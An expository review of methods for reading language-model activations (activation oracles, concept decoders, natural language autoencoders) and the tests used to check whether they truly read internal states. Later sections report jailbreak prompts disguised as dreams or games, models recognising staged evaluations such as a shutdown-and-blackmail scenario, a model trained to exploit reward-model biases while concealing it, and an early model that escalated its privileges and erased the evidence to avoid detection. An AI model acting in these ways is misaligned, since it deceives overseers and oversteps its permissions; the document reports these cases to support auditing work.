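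A linear probe is too small to contain a model of human reasoning, but a frozen language model with 4,097 trained weights in front of it already contains one. A penalty on the number of trained weights therefore does little to exclude a reporter that simulates human reasoning, which weakens the case for small reporters in the debate over eliciting latent knowledge. Pepper and colleagues argue that a scale and a bias can't learn patterns that depend on the input, which leaves fewer ways for training to go wrong. That is true of the conversion itself, which treats every direction in the activation alike, but the frozen layers after it still respond to each activation differently.

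One of their experiments shows the difficulty. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", which it correctly completes with "Athens" without mentioning Plato. They generated ten descriptions of the activation at each layer and position. With the trained adapter, at least one description named the unstated intermediate fact, such as Plato, in 91.0 per cent of 500 such cases, against 56.4 per cent without training and 85.6 per cent for linear probes. The target may well have represented Plato as a step towards answering "Athens", but the reporter could also write "Plato" from an activation that represents only *The Republic*, because the frozen model has learned who wrote the book.

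Anthropic raises the same concern about activation oracles with the example of a model talking to an Irish user. The model's activations may encode several clues about the user without encoding the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict users' backgrounds could combine the clues itself and report that the model believes the user is Irish. Training fewer weights wouldn't prevent this, since the knowledge needed to recognise an Irish user is already in the frozen weights.

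## Tests of whether the answer comes from the activations, 2025 to 2026

An activation oracle can score equally well by inferring for itself that a user is Irish or by finding that conclusion in the activations. Starting in September 2025, several groups designed tests to distinguish these two methods, and reporters did much worse on most of the tests.

### Answering from recovered text

Text inversion is hard to rule out because activations almost always determine the input text, and the training of activation oracles includes recovering it. A reporter that has recovered the text can answer as any language model would after reading it.

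Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared reporters with a control, an ordinary copy of the same model that received the phrase and the question as text and had no access to activations. They used the six kinds of fact from Pan and colleagues' test, such as a country's currency. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

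| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reporter | 64 | 61 |
| Patchscopes, untrained | 38 | 27 |
| Text and question, no activations | 64 | 68 |

The trained reporter had no advantage over a model that read the input. The researchers then tested whether inversion, which means rebuilding a text from its activations, could explain the reporter's score. They trained a Llama model to do this on 8.8 million passages. An ordinary copy of Llama read the rebuilt text, mistakes included, and averaged 64 per cent on the same questions. A reporter could therefore get its whole score by inversion, although this doesn't prove that the trained reporter works that way. Inversion from a single activation was harder, and the average was 31 per cent with the better of two inversion models.

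### Facts about people who don't exist

A better test asks for something the target network has learned but the reporter couldn't guess or find in the text. Millicent Li and colleagues built the PersonaQA dataset for this purpose. It describes fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. The researchers fine-tuned a target network on generated biographies and interviews, then gave the reporter activations from questions about these people.

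In the first version of the dataset, each person's attributes fit the origin that their name suggests. The trained reporter averaged 33 per cent overall and scored 72 per cent on countries. But a model given only the text scored 36 per cent on countries, even though it had never encountered the people, because it could guess from their names. After the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, the reporter scored no more than 8 per cent on any of food, drink, music, sport and board games. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned. In a third version, with invented names and attributes, the reporter scored zero on everything.

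To test whether the reporter failed on the third version only because it had never seen the invented words, the researchers first trained it on biographies from that invented world. It still scored zero. A linear probe choosing among ten options scored 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, so the activations contained at least some of the information. However, the comparison favours the probe, because it trained on about 2,600 labelled examples of exactly this task and only had to choose from a list.

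Karvonen and colleagues responded by testing their activation oracles on their own version of the shuffled dataset, since the original wasn't public. Their version covers 100 people, with 500 biographies and interviews for each. The oracle received the activations from "My name is" followed by a name, and answered open questions such as what the person's favourite food is. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without training to about 14 per cent with the full training mixture. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent, but narrower training mixtures did about as well on that model, so the result is little evidence for the value of varied training.

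The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models. Shuffling removes most of the information a name carries about the answer. Some of the gain over the untrained model might still come from better-formed guesses, since a short answer naming a popular food will sometimes be right.

It is also unclear what a perfect reporter would score. Often only three to five people share an attribute, which is too few to train a probe for comparison. The fine-tuned networks answered over 80 per cent of open questions correctly but did barely better than chance on the same questions rephrased as yes/no. A network that has memorised how a biography continues may not represent somebody's favourite food when it processes the name. A score of 14 per cent could therefore be poor, or it could mean that the reporter recovered a large part of the information in the activations.

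### Released oracles on unmodified models

Activation oracles have succeeded mostly on target networks that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the published oracles on ordinary Qwen3 models, mostly the 32-billion-parameter version, as the models worked through problems.

Many answers were too vague to be wrong. Across 77 questions about the model's reasoning, a judge model classified 49.4 per cent of the answers as generic. A typical generic answer was that the model is uncertain about its calculations, which could apply to almost any mathematics problem.

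Other answers were specific and false. On a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle described the model as considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". On a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned the number of fish in a pond and the eggs laid by two hens. The first answer is partly right, because the plate and "BANANA" problems both involve counting arrangements, but it would mislead a user who didn't have the text.

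The researchers gave the model simple arithmetic problems and asked the oracle which number the model was about to output. The oracle kept answering "10" and "12", even for 1 + 1 and for problems whose correct answers were 138 and −8,369. The model may not have computed the harder sums in advance, but that can't explain the failure on 1 + 1. The researchers note that the correct number may have ranked high among the oracle's less likely answers, but they didn't check.

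In another test, Jakkli and colleagues checked whether the oracle could detect sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to please the user. They chose moral dilemmas in which a hint about the user's opinion reliably reversed Qwen's verdict, but Qwen's written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Given activations from the whole reply, the oracle separated influenced from uninfluenced replies with an AUROC of 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but it was scored on its own training examples, so this is only weak evidence that the activations contained a usable signal.

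The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why Qwen was about to backtrack in its reasoning. About 10 per cent of its answers at 2,300 such points were specific and correct. This fell to about 5 per cent when the researchers excluded answers that a language model could also get from the preceding text. A model given only the few words at the point of reading, without activations, got none of 181 cases right, but it got 51 right when it was also given the user's prompt.

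To check for text inversion, the researchers edited the earlier reasoning so that Qwen backtracked for a different reason, but they didn't change the words whose activations the oracle received. The oracle's answer changed correctly in eight of 15 cases. In all eight, it repeated a word from the text just before those words. For example, after an edit that made Qwen check the last digit of 17 × 23, the oracle mentioned uncertainty "beyond the last digit", and the phrase "units digit" came right before the unchanged words.

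A reporter can also answer without using the activations. Qwen models have learned about events that the Chinese government censors, and so has an oracle made from Qwen. In nine checks on three such topics, the oracle detected censorship five times with activations and seven times without them. An ordinary Qwen model that read the transcript also detected it five times. The researchers suspect that training the oracle partly removed the model's own censorship.

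The oracles showed some ability on tasks close to their training. When choosing among four possible reasons for a change of course, the oracle was correct 66 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a model given only the text. The test had 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

### Identical words, different internal states

A test can separate reading from guessing by holding the words fixed while the state of the network changes. Let H₁ and H₂ be activations taken at the same tokens in two different states, and let q be a question with different correct answers in the two. The measure is

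effect of the state = P(yes | H₁, q) − P(yes | H₂, q)

A reporter that ignores the activations, or recovers only those tokens, scores zero.

Jakkli and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 25 pairs of problems. One problem in each pair was complete, for instance giving the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other lacked information needed to solve it. They took neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to" from the model's reasoning on the complete problem and inserted the same tokens into its reasoning on the incomplete one. The oracle reported missing information in 59 per cent of the complete cases and 57 per cent of the incomplete ones. It gave the same classification in 53 of 54 pairs and never identified what was missing.

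A result of zero is ambiguous because the state might not have differed at those positions. The inserted phrases came from a run in which nothing was missing, and the model may not have represented the gap while processing them. A probe trained on the same activations could settle this.

A positive result would also have needed careful interpretation, because attention carries information forward and the activations at a neutral phrase can reveal the words of the problem before it. A reporter could recover those words and infer by itself that the width is missing. Making the entire text identical would rule this out, but an unmodified network computes the same activations for the same text, so researchers have to change the network by fine-tuning it or adding a vector to its activations.

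Reporters do much better on tests that change the network. When Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" vector to Qwen's activations, Qwen's reply about its day hardly changed and a model reading the reply detected nothing, but the oracle's answers mentioned the mysteries of the sea. In one condition of *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, models with different secret words produce controlled, uninformative text. An oracle trained on the original model still recovered many of the words when the models had learned to give hints.

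For an unmodified network, several runs together give the best available evidence:

| Run | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The question with no activations | Answers that come from the reporter's own knowledge |
| The question with the full text, given to a strong model | Anything a careful reader could infer |
| The same tokens from two different contexts | Whether the answer depends on more than the nearby words |
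| A probe on the same activations | Whether the information is there to read |

The workshop version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that future evaluations always include tasks on which text inversion can't help and a run without activations.

### How much confidence an answer deserves

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess, because training never taught them to express uncertainty. A score for each answer would help if it were calibrated, meaning that answers with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. The usual measure groups the answers by confidence and computes

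calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to obtain such a score, using the Taboo test with 20 secret words. Without activations, the input would be the same for every word, so no method could be right more than one time in 20. Each method answered 6,000 questions with each of four oracles.

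The simplest method was to ask the oracle how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Another was to ask the same question 20 times with some randomness and take the share of the most common answer. A third, called forced choice, was to compute the probability the oracle gave each of the 20 candidate words and pick the highest. The AUROC columns show how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones.

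| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, forced choice | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement of 20 answers | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The stated number was useless. The Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6 oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Torrielli and colleagues got useful information from the same question by measuring the probabilities the oracle gave to five labels, from "very low" to "very high", instead of using its written answer.

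Forced choice also gave the right secret word in a third to a half of the cases where the oracle's free-text answer contained none of the 20 candidates. Almost all wrong free-text answers were of this kind, and they were often words such as "secret" or "password", which take probability away from the correct word. Low free-text scores, such as those on PersonaQA, may therefore understate how much the activations affect a reporter.

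But an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidates. The best substitute is agreement between repeated answers. Torrielli and colleagues used five known secret words to calibrate this measure for each oracle, adjusting the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. That calibration might not carry over to another kind of question. Agreement also can't show where an answer came from, since an oracle that outputs "10" for every sum would have perfect agreement.

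### Blind spots that training creates

A reporter's confidence is especially misleading when training has taught it to leave something out. For example, oracles trained on a Taboo model's activations suppress its secret word. Bersia and Gaintseva measured this effect in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, using copies of Qwen3-8B with five secret words. The table shows results for copies fine-tuned only on Taboo games in which they gave hints.

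| Activations used to train the oracle | Secret word named exactly | Word or close associate named |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The second row shows that training on a modified network does some general harm, but the third shows a further loss tied to one word. All the oracles did worse on copies that had learned to refuse requests for the secret, and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

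Bersia and Gaintseva also fine-tuned networks to hide both "leaf" and "moon", and gave their activations to two oracles. The oracle trained on a "leaf" network assigned a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the other did the reverse. Both oracles received the same activations, so the difference must come from the oracles themselves.

This complicates training a reporter on the model that needs auditing. The experiment covers one base model and five common words, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in less artificial cases.

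### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked whether reporters help explain behaviour that nobody had planted. They built a system called CHIVE, in which one model looks for unexpected behaviour in another and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the output of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

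The experiments provided claims known to be true or false. A claim that an edit affects the behaviour counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims are plausible because the investigating model chose to test each of them.

Claude Opus 4.8 then judged each claim. In the control condition, it had only the transcript. In each of the others, it also had one tool that reads the target's activations, which it could call up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder, a reporter trained to write descriptions that a second model can use to rebuild the activation.

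For both Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B, the judge did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. Having Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight didn't help either. The tools did change some of the judge's answers, but the gains were about equal to the harm from missing or misleading output.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement that one caused the other for 0.6 per cent of the true claims.

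Karvonen, Ong and colleagues think this explains the contrast with Taboo. A planted secret shows up as a concept that isn't in the text, so an auditor can look for what doesn't belong. The cause of an ordinary mistake is already in the prompt, and the hard part is telling which of many features mattered.

The test is demanding because it concerns what the network would do with a different input from the one that produced the activations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) suggest in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that activations may contain little information about this. Nobody knows how well even a perfect reader of activations could do, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

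Bazzani and Mossing also found a case where descriptions of activations were more useful than the text. They had Qwen3-8B estimate the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone on book period and native language, so the evidence was in the text. The descriptions provided information that Qwen couldn't state when asked, but an auditor with a stronger model wouldn't have needed them.

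### Whether a model reads itself better than others do

Belinda Li and colleagues trained several models to describe directions in Llama 3.1 8B. They proposed the privileged access hypothesis, which says that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Text inversion can't easily account for their results on directions from a sparse autoencoder, because such directions don't come from any particular text.

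The researchers found that the target model explained itself better than other trained models did on three tasks: describing directions, predicting how replacing an internal activation would change the output, and predicting how removing part of the prompt, such as a hint, would change it. When describing the difference between two activations, the target, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 32.0, compared with 12.3 for Qwen3-8B and 20.6 for Llama 3.1 70B, even after the researchers had aligned the 70B model's input. With only 0.8 per cent of the training examples, self-explanation matched a method that looks up the most similar known direction and copies its description.

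However, Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with different weights, scored 32.4 on the same task. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that results like these follow from the architecture, because only a different model has to convert the activations into its own format. The figures from Millicent Li and colleagues fit this explanation. Ministral answered 68 per cent of the fact questions from text, but averaged only 8 per cent when they trained it to read Llama's activations.

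Other tests give the hypothesis less support. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of prompt edits on themselves and on each other. Training improved the predictions, but each model learned to predict the other as well as that model learned to predict itself. Barez and colleagues describe a similar finding, that models estimate their own sampling temperature no better than they estimate other models'.

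A shared format is still a good practical reason to make a reporter from a copy of the target. But a copy shares most of the target's knowledge and mistakes, so its guesses will often match what the target represents, which makes guessing harder to detect. If the target and its copy both associate a name with Italy, the answer "Italy" will be right whether or not the reporter used the activations.

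## Reports that must allow the activation to be rebuilt, 2025 to 2026

Most of the reporters described so far were trained on written answers, so a good guess scored as well as a correct reading. An alternative is to pass the information through a narrow channel, such as a list of concepts or a paragraph of text, and reward the reporter for how well a second model can use the result. Researchers can grade the second model without knowing what the activation means, because they compare its output with real text or with the original activation. Entrants in the 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge had proposed a similar reward for their auxiliary models.

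### A list of sixteen concepts

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) splits the reporter into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activation into a short list of concepts, and the decoder answers questions from that list without receiving the activation. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts have to be useful for many questions.

The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 directions. For the activation h at one position, it computes

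h′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁h + b)

W₁ and b give every direction a score, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W₂ maps the result back to a vector of the original width. The decoder is a copy of the target network, Llama 3.1 8B, with a LoRA adapter. It receives h′ at a placeholder, as Pan and colleagues' reporter received h.

Specifying which 16 of the 32,768 concepts were chosen takes about 196 bits. If each of the 16 scores takes another 16 bits, the channel carries at most about 450 bits per position, compared with 65,536 for the activation itself. People can also inspect what the channel carries, because the researchers generated a description of every concept from the texts that activate it most. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post about the same approach, presents sparse concepts as useful for this reason, not as a solution to superposition.

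The first stage of training needs no labels. Each example is a passage of web text cut into three segments of 16 tokens. The target network processes the first two, the encoder reads the activations of the middle one, and the decoder has to predict the last one from the concepts:

loss = −Σ log P(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, concepts)

where sₜ is the token at position t of the last segment. The second stage freezes the encoder and trains the decoder on questions about what the target network assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married.

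Many concepts fell out of use in long training runs. In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third stopped appearing among the top 16 for any token. The researchers added a loss term that moves the 500 unused concepts closest to the current activation towards it, which kept over 90 per cent of the dictionary in use.

Huang and colleagues measured how understandable the concepts were by testing how well each description predicts where its concept is active in new text. This score rose with more training data but began to level off around 100 million tokens. The concepts scored higher than the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the same text when there were less than 36 million tokens, but with more data, an autoencoder allowed 50 active features overtook them. Autoencoders trained to preserve the target's output also levelled off, while those trained to reconstruct the activation kept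 improving. The researchers suspect that matching outputs is too easy to keep providing a useful signal.

On questions about users' gender and age, which the researchers had left out of training, the decoder matched a LatentQA reporter that read the whole activation, despite its own narrow input. This required a first training stage of at least 36 million tokens. A version whose encoder was a fixed sparse autoencoder did poorly.

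Another test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. The decoder received the activations from the prompt and a question about what the assistant was thinking. When the prompt disguised the request as part of a dream, the decoder recognised the dangerous request half the time, while every other method did so less than 30 per cent of the time. When the prompt disguised it as a storytelling game, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's score, so the 16 concepts had left out information needed for the task. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the best of three wordings of the question for each method and type of jailbreak.

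In a third test, the target was asked for a large prime number and given the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards how it got the answer, it usually made up a clever calculation. The decoder often reported the shortcut, especially without the bottleneck, and LatentQA did almost as well. But the shortcut was in the prompt, so text inversion would be enough to pass this test.

Researchers can use the concept list to check the decoder's more surprising answers. Llama often gets decimals wrong, for example by answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts were involved, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30 per cent of cases, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90 per cent. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error.

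The evidence is weaker in another case, where the decoder attributed refusals of harmful requests to concern about legal liability. A concept related to law was highly active in 48 of 50 refusals, but its description also covers full stops and references to future events. Some concept lists are hard to interpret. For one user the target had assumed was male, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

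### A paragraph in place of the list

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model describes an activation in ordinary text, and a second model must rebuild the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026 and trained NLAs for three Claude models and several open ones.

The verbalizer is a copy of the target network that turns an activation into text. It is prompted to write four or five short pieces of text describing a vector. Software rescales the activation to a fixed length and inserts it in place of one token's embedding, the list of numbers that normally represents the token at the network's input. The best length is usually much greater than an ordinary embedding's. The researchers suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged and reaches the layers that can interpret it.

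The reconstructor turns the verbalizer's text back into an activation. It is a copy of the target network cut off after layer ℓ, where the original activation came from. It receives the text inside a fixed prompt, without the original passage. A learned matrix and a constant vector then convert its activation at the prompt's last token into the reconstruction ĥ.

Both models train to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

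L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from the mean and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 0.7. All activations are first rescaled to length 1, so the measure ignores their original length. When the reconstruction is rescaled too, as Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, the reward depends only on the angle between the two vectors and equals −2(1 − cos(h, ĥ)). It is 0 for a perfect match and −2 for a perpendicular vector.

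Researchers can train an NLA without labeling what activations mean, because they grade it against the original activation, which the target network computes from any text. They also don't have to choose questions in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to an unprompted statement than to an answer, because a question such as "Does the model represent the user as Russian?" suggests an answer.

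### Keeping the text readable

The loss does not require the text to make sense to a person. Plain copies of the target network wrote nonsense at first because the inserted activations were out of distribution. In some early runs, the text degenerated while the FVE went up.

The researchers therefore begin with a supervised warm start. They cut passages off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. They prompt it for the four or five features most important to a language model for predicting what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

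The warm start does use labels, but like LatentQA's, they describe the text rather than the activation. Claude has to imagine what the target network is processing. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and the summaries' style of short paragraphs and bold headings persists through the rest of training.

In the next stage, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from the verbalizer's descriptions. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its weights affect the reconstruction error only through the words it samples, and a word can't be adjusted by a small amount. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with lower-than-average error more likely. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.10, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.20, the average is 0.15, so the first two become more likely and the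 last two less likely.

A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the way it wrote after the warm start. In simplified form, training maximises

−‖h − ĥ‖² − β × KL(V ‖ V₀)

where V is the current verbalizer, V₀ is the warm-started one and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the next token have moved. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the warm start and this penalty are what keep the descriptions in fluent English. (The original training applies a logarithm to the error. Informal experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that removing it gives better writing at the same FVE.)

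The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of steps adds about the same amount. The NLAs for Claude ended at 0.6 to 0.8, and the open ones are similar. kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* gives 0.752 for Qwen2.5-7B on text like its training data. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* describes an outside reproduction for a larger model, in which the FVE rose from 0.53 to about 0.78 in 800 steps.

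### An independent version

Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. This version reads the middle layer of Qwen3-8B and writes up to 128 tokens. For the warm start, Chalnev used about 50,000 examples of the kinds used to train activation oracles, instead of summaries.

The reconstructions had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with the originals, which can't be compared directly with an FVE of 0.8. A cosine of 0.8 would give an FVE of 0.6 if the mean of the rescaled activations were zero, but 0.2 if all activations shared a large common component that reduced their average squared distance from the mean to 0.5.

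The reconstructor's output from a description was closer to the correct activation than to any of 999 others in 95.7 per cent of cases. Picking one activation out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, so a description can pass this test and leave out almost everything else about the activation. Chalnev also had a language model answer yes/no questions from the descriptions and compared its accuracy with that of linear probes on the same activations.

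| Property | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Adding multilingual text to the training data raised the last figure to 78.5 per cent. On sums with two-digit answers, a probe identified the first digit from the activation every time, but only 52 per cent of the descriptions included it.

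For a word problem about Alice giving away apples, one description mentioned Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev concludes that the reward favours guessing the surrounding text, because text that resembles the original passage puts the reconstructor into a similar state. Like an activation oracle, the verbalizer may also work out a result itself while writing.

### How much of an activation fits into a paragraph

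A description of 100 tokens from Qwen3-8B's vocabulary can contain at most about 1,720 bits. Information theory gives a rough idea of how good a reconstruction that allows. Suppose activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, with equal variance in each of d independent directions. Reaching a given FVE would then take at least

bits = (d/2) × log₂(1/(1 − FVE))

An FVE of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance, which halves the typical error and takes one bit per direction. For d = 4,096 and an FVE of 0.7, the formula gives about 3,560 bits, twice the most that 100 tokens can carry.

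NLAs can write several hundred tokens, but predictable English contains far less information per token than the maximum. The table includes two cases with 2 bits per token, an assumed figure for fairly predictable text.

| Description | Bits | Highest FVE with 4,096 equal directions | Equal directions it could cover at FVE 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens at the maximum | 1,720 | 0.44 | about 1,980 |
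| 500 tokens at 2 bits each | 1,000 | 0.29 | about 1,150 |
| 100 tokens at 2 bits each | 200 | 0.07 | about 230 |

A high FVE from a short text is therefore possible only if activations have far fewer effective dimensions than their width, or some other structure that the two models can use. In Pepper and colleagues' topic activations, for example, about 200 directions accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation. If exactly 90 per cent were spread evenly across 200 directions and the description ignored the rest, an FVE of 0.7 would take only about 217 bits.

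This is only an illustration, because real activations are not Gaussian. The target network computes them from text, and the reconstructor starts with the same weights as the target's first ℓ layers. If the passage had only 20 tokens, quoting it would take at most 344 bits and could allow a very good reconstruction, no matter how many directions the activations vary along. NLA descriptions sometimes quote the passage, but they can't reproduce all of it in training because they are limited to under 500 tokens and the passages are longer.

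*NLA explanations can be shortened*, a post, describes experiments on Qwen3-8B that give some idea of how much of the text the reconstructor needs. A small penalty on length made descriptions 28 per cent shorter with almost no change in FVE. A larger one made them about 40 per cent shorter and lowered the FVE by 0.015. Part of the reduction in length came from terser wording. With the strongest penalty, the verbalizer usually wrote only a few words that repeated the end of the input, so the most recent words seem to improve a reconstruction the most for their length.

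### Tests with known answers and edited descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions became more informative during training, using five tasks where they could anticipate what the activation contained. Performance generally improved as the FVE rose for all three Claude models, but some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification task. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results show progress within a training run but not that NLAs are better than reading the text.

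Better evidence comes from editing a description and observing what happens to the target network. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the network had already planned its rhyme. They then changed the plan:

1. Replace "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description.
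2. Have the reconstructor turn both the original and the edited description into activations.
3. Subtract the first from the second to get a direction, Δ.
4. Add this direction to the target's activation at the end of the line: h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the strength.

With a large enough α, the network stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

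Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the direction might only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it in the system prompt that even numbers earn a reward, and it usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, and the resulting direction produced more odd numbers than a random direction did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the direction must have affected something earlier in the network's computation. The behaviour is fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

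Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the reply switched to it, and in one case they mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that some training prompts had been translated into English but their replies had not, and they later found such examples in the training data.

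### Signs that a model represents a test as a test

AI companies test how their models behave in staged situations, but a model that recognises a test might behave differently outside it. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail the engineer or mention a test in its reasoning, but an NLA description contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

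To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript's replies and had a grader check the NLA's descriptions for references to a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one description contained such a reference. More than 5 per cent of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions in coding, 26 per cent for a standard programming benchmark and under 1 per cent for ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share them.

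The rule of one in 50 affects these numbers, because a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would still flag about 5 per cent of transcripts if its errors were independent. The researchers call the rule arbitrary and use the results only to compare conditions. The measure moved as expected. It rose when they added a direction associated with being tested and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were within the noise.

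The measure can also miss awareness that the model openly expresses. On the blackmail test, the model's output mentioned the test more often than the NLA flagged it. Random sampling often missed the passage that mentioned the test, but even the descriptions of tokens right beside such a passage didn't refer to one. Šekrst and Geld add that the network might represent something else that sets tests apart, such as artificial-looking prompts.

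Success is easier to judge when the motive has been planted. The researchers used a version of Haiku 3.5 whose training data described a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score replies during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases without admitting it, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. An automated auditor succeeded if it found the motive behind the odd behaviour. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one.

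The NLA's training text didn't mention the fictional study, but both halves of the NLA started as copies of the altered model, whose weights already contained information about the study. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network revealed the motive, while an NLA for a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not what connected them. NLAs didn't help the auditors find significantly more of the odd behaviours.

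Anthropic has continued to use NLAs on models that had not been altered for a test. Bazzani and Mossing describe cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor its output. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview wrote an exploit to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence, and the NLA descriptions characterised the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

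### Hidden codes and false details

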